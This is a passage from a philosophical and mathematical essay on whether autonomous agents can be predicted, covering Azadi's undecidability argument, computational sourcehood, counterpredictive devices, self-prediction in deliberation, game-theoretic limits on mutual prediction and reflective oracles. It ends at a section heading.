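Forecasters grade predictions on a scale. One of their measures, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened, adds these up for each forecast, and averages the totals over all forecasts. For yes/no events, the score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The delivery robot recharges one step in five when every parcel goes to the far office. A visitor who gives it an 80% chance of delivering at every step scores 0.32, while a visitor who is always certain that it will deliver scores a worse 0.40. Irreducibility would not prevent either visitor from making these forecasts.

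### The cook and the safe

Bringsjord, whom Krumm and Müller quote, called Wolfram's account "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong", because a will can appear free without being free. The same objection applies to autonomy. Rule 30, a cellular automaton, may well be computationally irreducible, but nobody thinks it makes its own decisions. The lack of a shortcut for predicting a system may explain why nobody can anticipate what it does, but it doesn't establish whether the system governs itself.

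Krumm and Müller therefore propose a different property, computational sourcehood, which does not depend on speed. In their example, a cook named John chooses among thousands of breakfasts. Some mornings he makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup in memory of his late Canadian wife, and on others he makes pho in memory of a trip to Vietnam. A computer locked in a safe predicts his choice from a scan of his apartment, including his brain, taken the night before. For this example, they assume that physics is deterministic and computable.

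Anyone who reads the computer's prediction can claim that John's memories that morning made no difference, since the data from the night before were enough to determine the result. The challenge to his freedom is that someone can apparently reproduce his decision without the thoughts he considers essential to it. This challenge is the same whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast.

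On this view, John has reason to worry if the computation in the safe predicted the omelette without containing counterparts of his thoughts. But if every successful prediction has to reproduce his thoughts in some form, one can identify John with that pattern of thoughts rather than with the matter in his apartment. John is then the source of the decision wherever the pattern occurs, including in the safe.

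The formal version uses universal Turing machines, which can run any other machine from a written description. Let p_T be the description of a machine T. A universal machine U satisfies

U(p_T, x) = T(x)

for every T and every input x on which T halts. Krumm and Müller conjecture that, for most machines T, any such U must produce these outputs by some form of step-by-step simulation of T.

They show that a standard universal machine from a textbook by Frederick Hennie works this way. It keeps a copy of T's tape and current state and updates them one step at a time, and an observer can read them at the end of each cycle. But the conjecture cannot hold for every T. Suppose T computes an enormous prime number and then halts without output. Someone could build a universal machine that recognises T's description and halts at once.

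It is also hard to define what it means for one computation to contain another. The obvious test is whether some simple procedure can read T's successive states from U's. Krumm and Müller found two problems with this:

- Suppose a machine does nothing but make one mark on its tape per step. A read-out procedure can count the marks and run T for that many steps itself. The clock then passes as a simulation of every machine, even if the procedure may take only a time proportional to the length of what it reads.
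- Suppose a universal machine does simulate T step by step but encrypts the parts of T's tape that it is not using, with a code that takes exponentially long to calculate. The simulation is really there, but no simple procedure can read it. Their argument for this is informal and rests on three explicit assumptions.

Their final version replaces simplicity with preservation of structure, so similar states of T must correspond to similar states of U. They show that the clock fails this test under one natural measure of similarity, but they could not define similarity rigorously in general and did not settle the conjecture.

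Even a proof would not make John unpredictable, because the story assumes that the computer correctly predicts his breakfast. Sourcehood limits how an observer can predict an agent, since the prediction must contain a working copy of the agent. Not every agent with some autonomy has sourcehood. The delivery robot lacks it, because the engineer can predict the robot's actions by dividing by 5, without representing any of the battery levels in between.

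### From autonomy to undecidability

Azadi tries to derive unpredictability from a definition of autonomy that mentions neither unpredictability nor computing power. If the derivation worked, it would be more informative than Sanchis's definition, which simply requires an autonomous agent to choose nondeterministically. It has four steps:

1. An agent is autonomous if and only if it meets three conditions (Definition 4). Its present input does not fully determine its internal state. Its own internal logic helps to generate its actions, so that outside stimuli do not fully determine them. It can also both read from its environment and write to it.
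2. Any autonomous agent that aims to achieve arbitrary goals must be Turing-complete (Theorem 1).
3. For every autonomous agent, there is some property P such that no program can determine, for all starting states of the agent and its environment, whether the pair will ever reach a state with P (Theorem 2).
4. Whenever such a question is undecidable, the system is computationally irreducible from at least some starting states (Theorem 3). An observer then has no substantially faster way to predict it than simulating it.

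Azadi concludes that unpredictability is "constitutive of what it means to be a truly autonomous agent".

### A robot with one bit

A very small agent shows that Definition 4 does not lead to undecidability. Suppose a robot has one bit of memory and stands next to a light switch. At each step it reads the switch and its bit, then sets the switch to on if the bit is 1 and to off if the bit is 0. The new bit is 1 if the old bit and the old switch position differ, counting on as 1 and off as 0, and 0 otherwise.

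| Bit and switch now | Bit and switch one step later |
|---|---|
| 0, off | 0, off |
| 1, off | 1, on |
| 1, on | 0, on |
| 0, on | 1, off |

The robot meets all three conditions. Its next bit depends on its present bit as well as on the switch, its bit determines what it does, and it both reads and sets the switch. Yet the robot and the switch have only four joint states. If they start at 0 and off, nothing changes, and from any other start they cycle through the other three states forever. A property P is a set of joint states, so there are 16 properties and four starting points. One could answer every question of the form "will it ever reach P?" with a list of 64 entries.

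One of Azadi's own lemmas shows that such questions are decidable for machines with finitely many states. Theorem 2 is therefore false as stated, and the error comes from the proof of Theorem 1. That proof matches a universal Turing machine's states to the agent's states, its rules to the agent's internal logic, and its tape to the environment. Azadi says the three conditions make each match possible, but they require only that the agent have some internal state, some logic of its own and some environment to act on. They do not guarantee the right rules, an unlimited tape or enough states (a light switch, for example, can store only one bit).

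So the proof shows that somebody could build an agent that meets Definition 4 and can simulate any computer, but not that every agent that meets the definition can do this. The alternating machine, which scores a full bit on both information measures of autonomy, also has too few states to do this on its own.

The definition alone does not establish the conclusion, so the argument also depends on the phrase "arbitrary goals", which appears in Theorem 1 but not in the wording of Theorem 2. If the phrase means any state of the agent's surroundings, achieving such goals does not require much computing power. A cleaning robot that visits all 40 rooms of a building in turn will reach any given room, and it needs only enough memory to keep track of its place. If the goals include completing any computation that a program can complete, the agent must be Turing-complete, but only because the premise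 already assumes it.

The other phrase is "suitable environment", from the proof of Theorem 2. A Turing machine's head has only finitely many states, and the machine gets its power from combining them with an endless tape. The same head's behavior could be undecidable with an endless tape and completely predictable with a short one. The environment makes the difference, since the head is equally autonomous in both cases. Even when the agent is as simple as a thermostat, some questions about the agent and environment together will be undecidable if the environment can run any program by itself.

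A defender could try to fill the gap with Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence. As Tabatabaei Ghomi explains it, the principle includes the conjecture that any process is universal unless it settles into a constant or oscillating pattern. The conjecture would not cover the one-bit robot, which settles into such a pattern from every starting state. For more complicated agents, the argument would rest on a conjecture that researchers have confirmed for only a few automata, rather than on a claimed theorem.

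### From undecidability to irreducibility

A separate problem with Theorem 3 is that its proof starts from the claim that the question "will it ever reach P?" is undecidable for some individual starting states. This is never true, because only an infinite class of questions can be undecidable, not a single question about one starting state.

The rest of the proof would fail even without this mistake. It assumes that an observer can calculate the state at any step t much faster than by simulation. The observer could then check steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, and would eventually find P if the system ever reaches it, but ordinary simulation can do that too. To decide whether the system ever reaches P, the observer would also need to be able to recognise when it never will. Faster checking doesn't make this possible, because there are still infinitely many steps to check.

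A system can raise undecidable questions and still have an excellent shortcut for predicting its behavior. Suppose the robot that opens a fire door if and only if an arbitrary program T stops is made slower, so that it counts its own steps and advances T by one step only when the count is a power of 2. There is still no general method for determining whether the door will ever open. But predicting what the robot will be doing at its millionth step requires simulating only 20 steps of T, and the shortcut saves more computation the further ahead one looks.

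Irreducibility does not imply undecidability of this kind either. Zwirn and Delahaye define irreducibility only for functions that some machine always finishes computing, so an observer with enough time can compute any value.

Azadi also derives the corollary that every autonomous system can perform irreducible computations, because it can simulate rule 110. The paper treats rule 110's irreducibility as established, but Matthew Cook proved only that the rule is universal. Zwirn and Delahaye still considered it only a candidate for irreducibility.

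### Short programs and long computations

Azadi's formal definition of irreducibility (Definition 3) is also faulty because it uses the length of a program to measure how long a computation takes. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s, written K(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs s on a fixed universal machine. Changing the machine changes K(s) by at most a constant that does not depend on s.

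For example, a thousand repetitions of "01" make 2,000 digits, but a very short program can print them. The shortest program that prints a typical record of 2,000 coin tosses has to contain more or less the whole record. Most strings are similarly hard to compress. Zwirn and Delahaye give a counting argument which implies that fewer than one string in a thousand has a complexity more than 10 bits below its length, because there are far fewer short programs than strings.

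A program that receives another string y as input may need fewer bits to produce x, and the smallest number it can manage with is the conditional complexity, K(x|y). Azadi calls a process P computationally irreducible if there is a constant c such that, for almost all inputs i,

K(P(i)|i) ≥ running time of P on i − c.

But if P is a deterministic program, anyone who has the input can get the output by running P. The shortest program that does this can't be much longer than P itself, so

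K(P(i)|i) ≤ |P| + c′,

where |P| is the length of P in bits and c′ is another constant. The right-hand side does not increase with the running time. If P is 1,000 bits long and runs for a million steps on one input and a billion on another, the complexity of its output stays below roughly 1,000 bits in both cases. The definition would require it to rise by almost a billion.

No deterministic program whose running time keeps growing with its input can satisfy this definition. A program that prints 0 and stops after three steps does satisfy it, with c = 3, because complexity is never negative. The definition therefore counts some of the most predictable programs as irreducible and excludes the long computations it was meant to cover.

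The claim that an irreducible system keeps generating new information involves the same confusion. Azadi states that the complexity of a system's whole history, given its starting state, grows in proportion to the number of steps. But if the system is deterministic, the program and the number of steps are enough to reproduce that history. Writing the number one million takes 20 bits, so describing a history of a million steps takes only a few dozen bits more than the program.

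Using running time instead repairs the definition. P is then irreducible if every program that correctly computes P(i) for all inputs i needs at least some fixed fraction of P's running time on almost all inputs. The condition must apply to programs that handle every input, because for any single input there is a program that prints the stored answer. This definition is close to what Azadi says informally, and it captures the part of Zwirn and Delahaye's definition that concerns speed. But the slow robot with the fire door shows that irreducibility in this sense does not follow from undecidability, so it needs a separate proof for each process.

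Zwirn and Delahaye had already rejected a definition based on Kolmogorov complexity. They pointed out that it would include an automaton that just adds a black cell to each end of its row at every step. It also fails for functions whose only values are 0 and 1. The second problem matters for agents because many of their decisions are between two options, and recording such a decision takes only one bit, however long the agent deliberates.

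They also considered Charles Bennett's logical depth, which is roughly the time that the shortest program for a string takes to produce it. But a single yes or no is never deep, because a tiny program can print it at once. They concluded that irreducibility lies in how successive states are related, not in any single state. Azadi suggests logical depth as a future refinement, but it would not solve this problem for an agent that makes yes/no decisions.

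### Whether undecidability can identify autonomous agents

Undecidability would be a poor test of autonomy, though Azadi hopes it will provide a principled distinction between autonomous systems and others. Some questions about what a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory will do are undecidable, even if the computer does nothing until somebody gives it a program. The same is true of the cellular automaton Rule 110. The delivery robot, by contrast, acts on its own internal state to keep its battery charged, yet if its list of parcels repeats, it is always decidable whether it will ever do a particular thing.

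The definition of an autonomous agent could require Turing-completeness in addition to Definition 4. This would exclude the idle computer and the one-bit robot, but undecidability would then follow from Turing-completeness alone, without the three conditions. The stricter definition would also exclude every agent with finite memory in a finite environment, including any animal that a finite machine can describe. Azadi acknowledges that real systems have limited resources and leaves the effect on autonomy to future work.

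The biological part of the argument has the same gap. Azadi claims that organisms with several interacting "organic codes" must be computationally irreducible. An organic code is a set of arbitrary correspondences, such as the genetic code, by which ribosomes match sequences of nucleotides to amino acids. Azadi observes that combining such codes can create rules capable of universal computation, and then concludes that the organism is Turing-complete. Some chemical systems may well be capable of universal computation, but having several codes does not guarantee it. For example, applying two fixed, finite tables in sequence is equivalent to applying a single finite table.

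### The exclusion of artificial agents

Although the theory of autonomy is computational, Azadi cites the biologist Johannes Jaeger and states that AI systems cannot have genuine agency or autonomy, however complex they are. The reason given is that they remain confined to algorithms. On this view, any sourcehood they seem to have only simulates agency.

This is hard to reconcile with Definition 4, which does not mention what an agent is made of. A program with a memory, its own procedure for choosing actions, and a connection to the outside world meets all three conditions. Azadi lists requirements that ordinary software would fail, such as harnessing energy from the environment to maintain its own organisation, but these belong to a separate definition of computational sourcehood, and Theorems 1 to 3 do not use them.

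Adding them to Definition 4 would not solve a deeper problem. The proofs treat an agent as something that follows rules and can imitate a Turing machine. If being confined to algorithms disqualifies a system from genuine agency, it also disqualifies the agents in the proofs. If it does not, it is no reason to exclude AI.

Azadi also bases advice on safety on this exclusion, writing that because AI systems lack genuine agency, safety work should rely on external controls and rigorous verification of what their algorithms do. But if Theorem 2 were correct, it would apply to any AI system that meets Definition 4, and there would be some questions about that system that no general method of verification could answer. The advice may still be sensible, since engineers can verify many particular programs, but denying that AI has agency doesn't make verification easier.

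### What remains of the thesis

A weaker claim survives these objections. Suppose an agent and its environment together have unlimited memory and can carry out any program, depending on how they start. Then no single method can determine, for every starting state, whether the agent will ever do X.

The speed limit on general predictors also applies to such an agent if it runs programs about as efficiently as a universal machine. Zwirn and Delahaye show that nobody can speed up a universal machine across all its inputs by more than a factor that grows like the square of a logarithm.

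Autonomy is relevant here because of the range of goals an agent can pursue. An agent that could adopt any goal expressible as a computation, and work out for itself how to achieve it, would have to be able to run any program. This is the best reading of "arbitrary goals", but it connects unpredictability with versatility rather than with where the goals come from or who controls the agent. A completely obedient machine that runs any program its owner gives it is just as versatile.

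Versatility does not make an agent hard to predict either, since a general-purpose computer can run nothing but payroll calculations. Tabatabaei Ghomi adds that, even if no single algorithm can predict every case, several algorithms may each handle a broad range of cases. To show that a particular agent is unpredictable to a fully informed observer, one would have to prove that the computation it actually uses to make decisions has no useful shortcut.

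An owner can also remove the undecidability by limiting the memory of a deterministic agent and its environment, though prediction may still be difficult in practice. The agent remains autonomous. It can keep its goals, its internal state and its control over its own actions, and it still meets all three conditions of Definition 4.

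## Agents that respond to predictions about themselves

The delivery robot behaves the same way whether or not anyone has made a forecast about it, but other agents react to forecasts. Voters read polls, poker players guess what their opponents expect, and a program can take a forecast as one of its inputs. Announcing a forecast to such an agent may make the forecast wrong, even if the forecaster knew everything about the agent beforehand.

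### The contrarian

Suppose an engineer wires a lamp to two keys, marked "on" and "off". A forecaster presses one to announce what the lamp will do a minute later, and the lamp then does the opposite. If 1 means on and 0 means off, a forecast of P puts the lamp in state 1 − P, so a correct forecast would have to satisfy P = 1 − P. The only solution is P = 1/2, but the keys only allow 0 or 1, so either forecast will be wrong.

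A forecast can still be right if it is hidden from the agent. A bystander who sees the forecaster press "on" can write "off" on a piece of paper and be right every time. The forecaster can do the same, as long as what is written on the paper doesn't affect the lamp.

This kind of unpredictability doesn't require autonomy. The key press alone determines the lamp's next state, so A0, the information that an agent's own state adds for someone who already knows the environment, is 0. If the engineer rewired the lamp to do whatever the forecaster announced, every forecast would be correct, even if the forecaster knew nothing about lamps.

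In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael asks what would happen if Laplace's all-knowing intelligence had to reveal its prediction to a device like this. The intelligence might know which key it was about to press and that the lamp would then do the opposite, but it could not press the correct key.

### MacKay on believing a forecast

Donald MacKay, who studied the brain as an information system, thought that a similar problem arises for anyone making a decision. MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, assumes for the sake of argument that the brain is a mechanism and that a super-scientist can calculate what it will do. The argument runs as follows:

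1. If the scientist describes how fast a man is breathing, reading the description may change his breathing. The scientist can allow for this and find a description that will be accurate once he has read it.
2. If the scientist describes the part of the man's brain that would register the description, no such allowance is possible. That part would already have to be in the state that reading the description produces.
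3. The man would therefore make the description out of date by believing it.
4. A true statement is one that anybody would be right to believe.
5. So the description is valid for the scientist but not true for everybody, and for the man himself the matter is logically indeterminate.

MacKay concludes that the man is right to believe that he has a decision to make and that it won't be made unless he makes it, even if physical causes fully determine what he does.

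The fourth premise is doubtful. "Ann has no idea that her friends are planning a party" may be true, although Ann would make it false by believing it. The scientist's hidden description could likewise be true but unavailable to one person. The second premise concerns a detailed brain state, but a forecast of the decision can be much less detailed. A man who hears that he will choose porridge may enter a new brain state and still choose porridge.

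When MacKay gave the argument as a talk, a Major Hume suggested a way around it. The scientist might calculate that a stubborn man who hears "porridge" will choose prunes, and so tell him "porridge" while privately predicting prunes. MacKay replied that the scientist could not claim that the man ought to believe the announcement, and that the private prediction would lose its validity if the man heard it. Both points are correct, but the scientist still knows what the man will choose.

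### Contrarians who work out the forecast

Hiding a forecast from an agent may not prevent the agent from responding to it. An insurer who refuses to cover a driver reveals a forecast without announcing it, and the driver may then take more care. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) considers an agent who can work out the forecast without any such clue.

Scriven calls someone contrapredictive if proving a forecaster wrong is worth more to them than any difference between their options. Suppose coffee is worth 5 to a customer, tea is worth 3, and surprising the forecaster is worth 4. If the forecast is coffee, choosing tea brings 3 + 4 = 7 instead of 5. If the forecast is tea, choosing coffee brings 9 instead of 3. Suppose also that the customer is rational, has all the forecaster's information, and has time to work out what follows from it. If that information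 implied that the customer would choose coffee, the customer would realise this and choose tea. So, Scriven argues, the information implies either a false prediction or none at all, and the forecaster cannot rationally predict the choice. Scriven regards this as more serious than the problem with announced forecasts, because there the forecaster can still make a prediction and keep it secret, whereas here the forecaster cannot make one at all.

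The customer could also toss a coin, but would then surprise the forecaster only half the time. If the customer could work out the forecast, they could surprise the forecaster every time. Scriven thinks a computer could easily meet these conditions, and concludes that determinism does not imply predictability, even in principle.

This argument has a gap. If the customer is deterministic and the forecaster's information is complete, that information implies what the customer will choose, whether or not anyone works it out. It then matters who can finish the calculation. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson pointed out that Scriven had tacitly assumed that the forecaster and the customer can both finish. Each has to allow for the other's calculation, so how much work either needs to do depends on how much the other does.

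For example, suppose the forecaster needs 1,000 steps more than the customer uses, and the customer needs 1,000 steps more than the forecaster uses. If they have f and c steps available, both can finish only if f ≥ c + 1,000 and c ≥ f + 1,000. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2,000, so at least one of them runs out of steps. If only the forecaster finishes, the forecast is correct, because the customer never learns what to defy. If the forecaster doesn't finish, it can only guess. Reversing the forecast to anticipate the customer's defiance doesn't help, because the customer responds to whatever the final forecast is.

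Lewis and Richardson accept that for every forecaster there could be a customer whom that forecaster cannot predict. This resembles the earlier result that one can build a contrary program to defeat any method that is too fast. But for every customer there could also be a forecaster with enough computing power to succeed, and Scriven needs a single customer who defeats every possible forecaster. A customer who could postpone the choice for as long as necessary would not be enough, because a forecaster could be equally patient. Either both would eventually finish or both would calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

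Their reply doesn't apply to the lamp, which receives the forecast directly and needs no time to work it out. No amount of computing power lets the forecaster press the correct key.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. The forecaster has to find a forecast that is still correct after people react.

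Suppose a robot reads a forecast that it will use the lift with probability p, and then uses the lift with probability

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p.

The more strongly people expect the robot in the lift, the less likely it is to go there. If the forecast is p, the robot uses the lift with probability f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p, so a forecast of 0.8 makes the probability 0.4. If the forecaster corrects the forecast to 0.4, the probability becomes 0.6, and further corrections give 0.5, 0.55 and 0.525. The forecast is correct when p = f(p), which gives p = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53. This value is called a fixed point of f. Each correction in this example halves the distance to the fixed point, but the forecaster can also solve the equation directly.

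A fixed point exists for any continuous reaction, meaning one in which small changes to the forecast cause only small changes in behaviour. The difference f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0, because f(0) is at least 0, and at most 0 when p = 1, because f(1) is at most 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and at that point f(p) = p.

The theorem doesn't apply to the original lamp, because the only possible forecasts are 0 and 1. If the engineer replaced the keys with a dial for entering any probability p from 0 to 1, and made the lamp turn on with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct. Scriven claims that a contrarian can also falsify statistical forecasts, for instance by doing something (100 − r)% of the time when the forecast is r%, but a forecast of 50% would be correct for this contrarian. For the lamp to falsify every forecast,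 its probability of turning on has to jump at some value of p. For example, it could always turn on when p is 0.5 or less and always stay off when p is higher.

Simon was writing about elections, and Scriven objects that voters' reactions to a forecast may change abruptly at 50%, where the forecast winner changes. Suppose 52% of voters plan to vote for a candidate, including 5% who will switch sides if a pollster forecasts that the candidate will win. The candidate will get 47% if the pollster forecasts a win and 52% otherwise, so no forecast of the candidate's share can be correct. If only 1% would switch, the pollster could correctly forecast 51%.

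The pollster also needs to know how people would vote without a forecast and how they would react to one. Scriven notes that a rich contrarian who could influence enough votes could repeat the poll, work out the forecast and make it wrong.

Even a continuous reaction to a forecast may have several fixed points. If a bank's customers hear that a share p of them will withdraw their savings, and a share 3p² − 2p³ then do so, a forecast of 0, one half or 1 will be correct if published. The forecaster therefore partly decides whether there is a run on the bank by choosing which of the three to publish.

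### Predicting one's own choice

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argue that someone who is still deciding whether to take a job shouldn't also estimate the probability that they will take it. Levi summed up this view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of it in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* The weak thesis is that people who are choosing do not assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any of their options, and the strong thesis is that they assign no probabilities to them at all.

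The main arguments for the strong thesis treat a probability as a betting rate. If someone would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 90, a bet that pays 200 if it rains, their betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45. Spohn argues that people have no such rate for their own options. Suppose someone prefers to stay at home and would go out only for a gain of more than 4. A bet on going out that costs 10 and pays 15 brings a net gain of 5, so they would take it and go out. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to prize but a net gain of only 2, so they would decline it. Whether they accept a bet therefore depends on the net gain, not the ratio.

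Rabinowicz replies that this argument assumes people who take the first bet are certain they will then go out, which is the kind of certainty the weak thesis rules out. The argument could instead assume they only think it likely, but then it would rule out too much. A bet on going to the gym next month would also give someone a reason to go, so by the same reasoning nobody could assign a probability to their own future actions. Levi accepts that people can assign such probabilities, as long as they are not making the choice now.

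Levi's own argument starts with someone who prefers option a to option b and can buy a bet that pays S if they choose a. They should be willing to pay any price up to S, because they can buy the bet and then choose a. Their betting rate for a is therefore 1. If this is also their probability, they are certain that they won't choose b, so by the weak thesis b is no longer available. Advice to choose the better option could then never rule out an option that was still available. Levi avoids this result by denying that the person should assign probabilities to a and b.

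Rabinowicz compares the buyer to a motorist behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but not to accelerate without changing lanes. Similarly, the buyer may be willing to buy the bet and choose a, but unwilling to buy the bet without knowing whether they will choose a. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that someone who is deliberating controls both whether they buy the bet and whether they choose a, so this doubt cannot arise.

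If Levi is right about this, the price of the bet reflects the person's control over the outcome, which is a good reason, as Rabinowicz concludes, not to treat it as a measure of what they expect. People may have probabilities for their present options without having betting rates for them. Levi accepts this but calls such probabilities "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, and Spohn also argues that these probabilities have no useful role.

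Rabinowicz suggests two uses for the probabilities people assign to their own choices. People can save time by not thinking hard about an unattractive option they are unlikely to choose, and the probabilities also help to explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known story, a man in Damascus learns that Death has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo and will be waiting in that city. As he becomes more inclined to go to Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there, which makes Damascus look safer. As he inclines towards Damascus, the reverse happens. He is reacting to a forecast about himself, much as the robot reacts to the forecast about the lift.

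In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Hájek rebuts many of the arguments for the thesis and suggests further uses for such probabilities. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that the disagreement is often about terminology, because the thesis holds in a model that defines probabilities by what people would bet but fails in a trivial extension of that model. This fits the exchange between Levi and Rabinowicz, who agree about the betting rates but disagree about what else could count as a probability.

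Even if people can predict their own choices, predicting a choice is different from making it. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists implant a chip that controls a volunteer's thoughts, then tell the volunteer about their plan to send him for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer predicts the walk from evidence about what the scientists will do. Someone who decides to go for a walk also expects to go, but bases that expectation on their reasons for going.

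The thesis is only about what the person making the decision can predict, so others may still be able to predict the decision. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Askell formulates a separate claim about observers. If an agent is free to choose, its choice can't always be predicted, even with full information and no randomness. This is true of announced forecasts, as the lamp shows. But if the forecast is hidden and the choice takes finitely many steps, an observer with full information and a fast enough computer could predict the choice by simulating the deliberation.

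### Rational players who cannot predict each other

Two agents may each try to predict the other. In matching pennies, players A and B each turn a coin to heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. When a win is worth the same to both, the game has one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In this equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2, so each can correctly predict the probability of the other's next move but not the move itself.

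In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that rational players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if their starting beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the opponents' actual strategies some positive probability, however small. The players are Bayesian, so they start with probabilities for the strategies their opponents may be using and update them after each round. Suppose B gives a probability of 98% to A always playing heads, 1% to always playing tails and 1% to alternating, starting with heads. If A is alternating, B will know it after two rounds. If A is instead copying B's previous move, which B has not considered, updating will never reveal it.

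John Nachbar argued that the condition is hard to meet when all the players are rational. Suppose A and B each assume that the other chooses every move by tossing the same coin, whose bias is unknown. Whenever A's forecast makes one move look even slightly better, a rational A plays that move for certain, and B chooses the same way. Neither is tossing a coin, so neither player's beliefs include what the other is doing.

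In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young (2001) prove a stronger result that doesn't require players to be Bayesian. In their example, two players each play heads or tails, and their choices determine the prize. If both play heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both play tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A plays heads and B plays tails, A buys B a coke. If A plays tails and B plays heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes these things.

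Suppose first that the players care only about the current round. If A expects B to play tails, A will play tails. If B predicts this, B will play heads, so A's forecast will be wrong. No pair of certain moves lets both players forecast correctly, so at least one of them must randomise. But a rational player randomises only when both moves look equally good. Suppose that buying the ice cream (both play heads) is worth −1 to B, the chips (A plays tails, B plays heads) 1, the coke (A plays heads, B plays tails) 1.2 and the milkshake (both play tails) −1.1. If B expects A to play heads with probability q, heads is worth 1 − 2q to B and tails is worth 2.3q − 1.1. These are equal only if q is exactly 21/43.

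B's forecast depends only on the moves so far and B's initial beliefs, so only finitely many forecasts are possible in any given round. If B's preferences were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that one of these forecasts leaves B exactly indifferent between its moves is zero, so at least one player forecasts badly in every round.

The general theorem also covers players who plan ahead. It makes these assumptions:

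- Two perfectly rational players repeat a game in which one's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, and in which every equilibrium of the exact version gives each move some probability.
- Nature draws small adjustments to the payoffs from a continuous range before the first round, and each player sees only their own payoffs.
- Each player forecasts the other from observed moves alone, by any method.

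If the adjustments are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not fall to zero. Play also does not settle close to an equilibrium.

The proof for players who plan ahead is harder, because their strategies could be complicated without being random. Foster and Young first show that if both players forecast well for a long stretch, neither can expect to gain much from the other. A player who strongly favoured one move would give the opponent an easy gain, so both must randomise in every round of the stretch. For that to happen, playing one move throughout the stretch must be exactly as good as playing the other, and almost no payoffs make the two equal.

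Only the players face this difficulty. Foster and Young note that an outside observer may find regularities in average behaviour, such as frequencies that approach those of an equilibrium. If the players care only about the current round, an observer who knows their tastes and forecasting methods can calculate nearly every move, because exact ties almost never occur and each player therefore nearly always has one best move. The players cannot predict each other because neither knows the other's tastes and each reacts to what the other does.

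### Reflective oracles

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle to find a set of strategies large enough to include the best responses of players who consider every strategy in the set possible.

*Reflective Oracles* (2015) explains why ordinary programs struggle to predict one another. If program A predicts B by simulating it, and B predicts A the same way, neither simulation ends. A general method of predicting programs would also fail on a program that, like the lamp, does the opposite of what is predicted.

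A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. For a program that always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose the contrarian program asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. The lamp had no key for this fixed point. *Reflective Oracles* proves that there is an oracle that follows these rules for every program at once.

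Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a Bayesian agent that gives some probability to every environment that a program with access to the oracle can generate. The agent can use the oracle to calculate its own best strategy, so that strategy is also a program with access to the oracle. This means that other agents of the same kind already give some probability to an environment containing this agent, so Kalai and Lehrer's condition holds even though all the agents are equally powerful.

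This doesn't contradict Foster and Young. The oracle construction guarantees a grain of truth when programs can calculate the payoffs. Foster and Young draw payoffs at random from a continuous range, which contains more numbers than there are programs, so the probability that programs can calculate the payoffs is zero.

No ordinary program can do everything a reflective oracle does. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a solution that is computable in the limit, meaning a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, but there may be no way to tell when it has. Someone who needs a forecast by a deadline could not rely on such a program. The paper also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own strategy.

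### Agents that include themselves in the world they predict

AIXI, the standard mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, predicts its observations by considering every environment a program could generate, with more weight on simpler ones. It treats its own actions as free inputs to the environment and does not predict them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that also predict their own actions, so each agent is uncertain about itself in the same way it is uncertain about the rest of the world.

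An agent can therefore learn about others from its own actions. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that agent gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that treats the other's choice as unrelated to its own does better by refusing, whatever it expects the other to do. Now suppose an agent is 90% confident that the other, which runs a similar program, will make the same choice. Cooperating then yields 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average, and refusing yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Meulemans and colleagues show that self-prediction allows forms of cooperation that traditional agents cannot achieve. They also prove that idealised versions of their agents can form consistent predictions of each other, including predictions about each other's predictions at every level.

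The agent in the example does well only if its 90% confidence is justified. If the other agent merely looked similar and always refused, the first agent would gain nothing by cooperating.

These agents assign probabilities to actions they have yet to choose, which Levi and Spohn advise against. Levi could reply that the calculation above uses only conditional probabilities, such as the probability that the other cooperates if this agent does. But Rabinowicz points out that conditional probabilities in both directions determine the unconditional ones. Suppose the agent is also 90% confident that it will match whatever the other chooses. If x is the probability that it cooperates and y is the probability that the other does, then x = 0.1 + 0.8y and y = 0.1 + 0.8x, so both equal 0.5, and the agent has implicitly assigned a probability to its own choice before making it.

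## Predicting what an agent will achieve without predicting its moves

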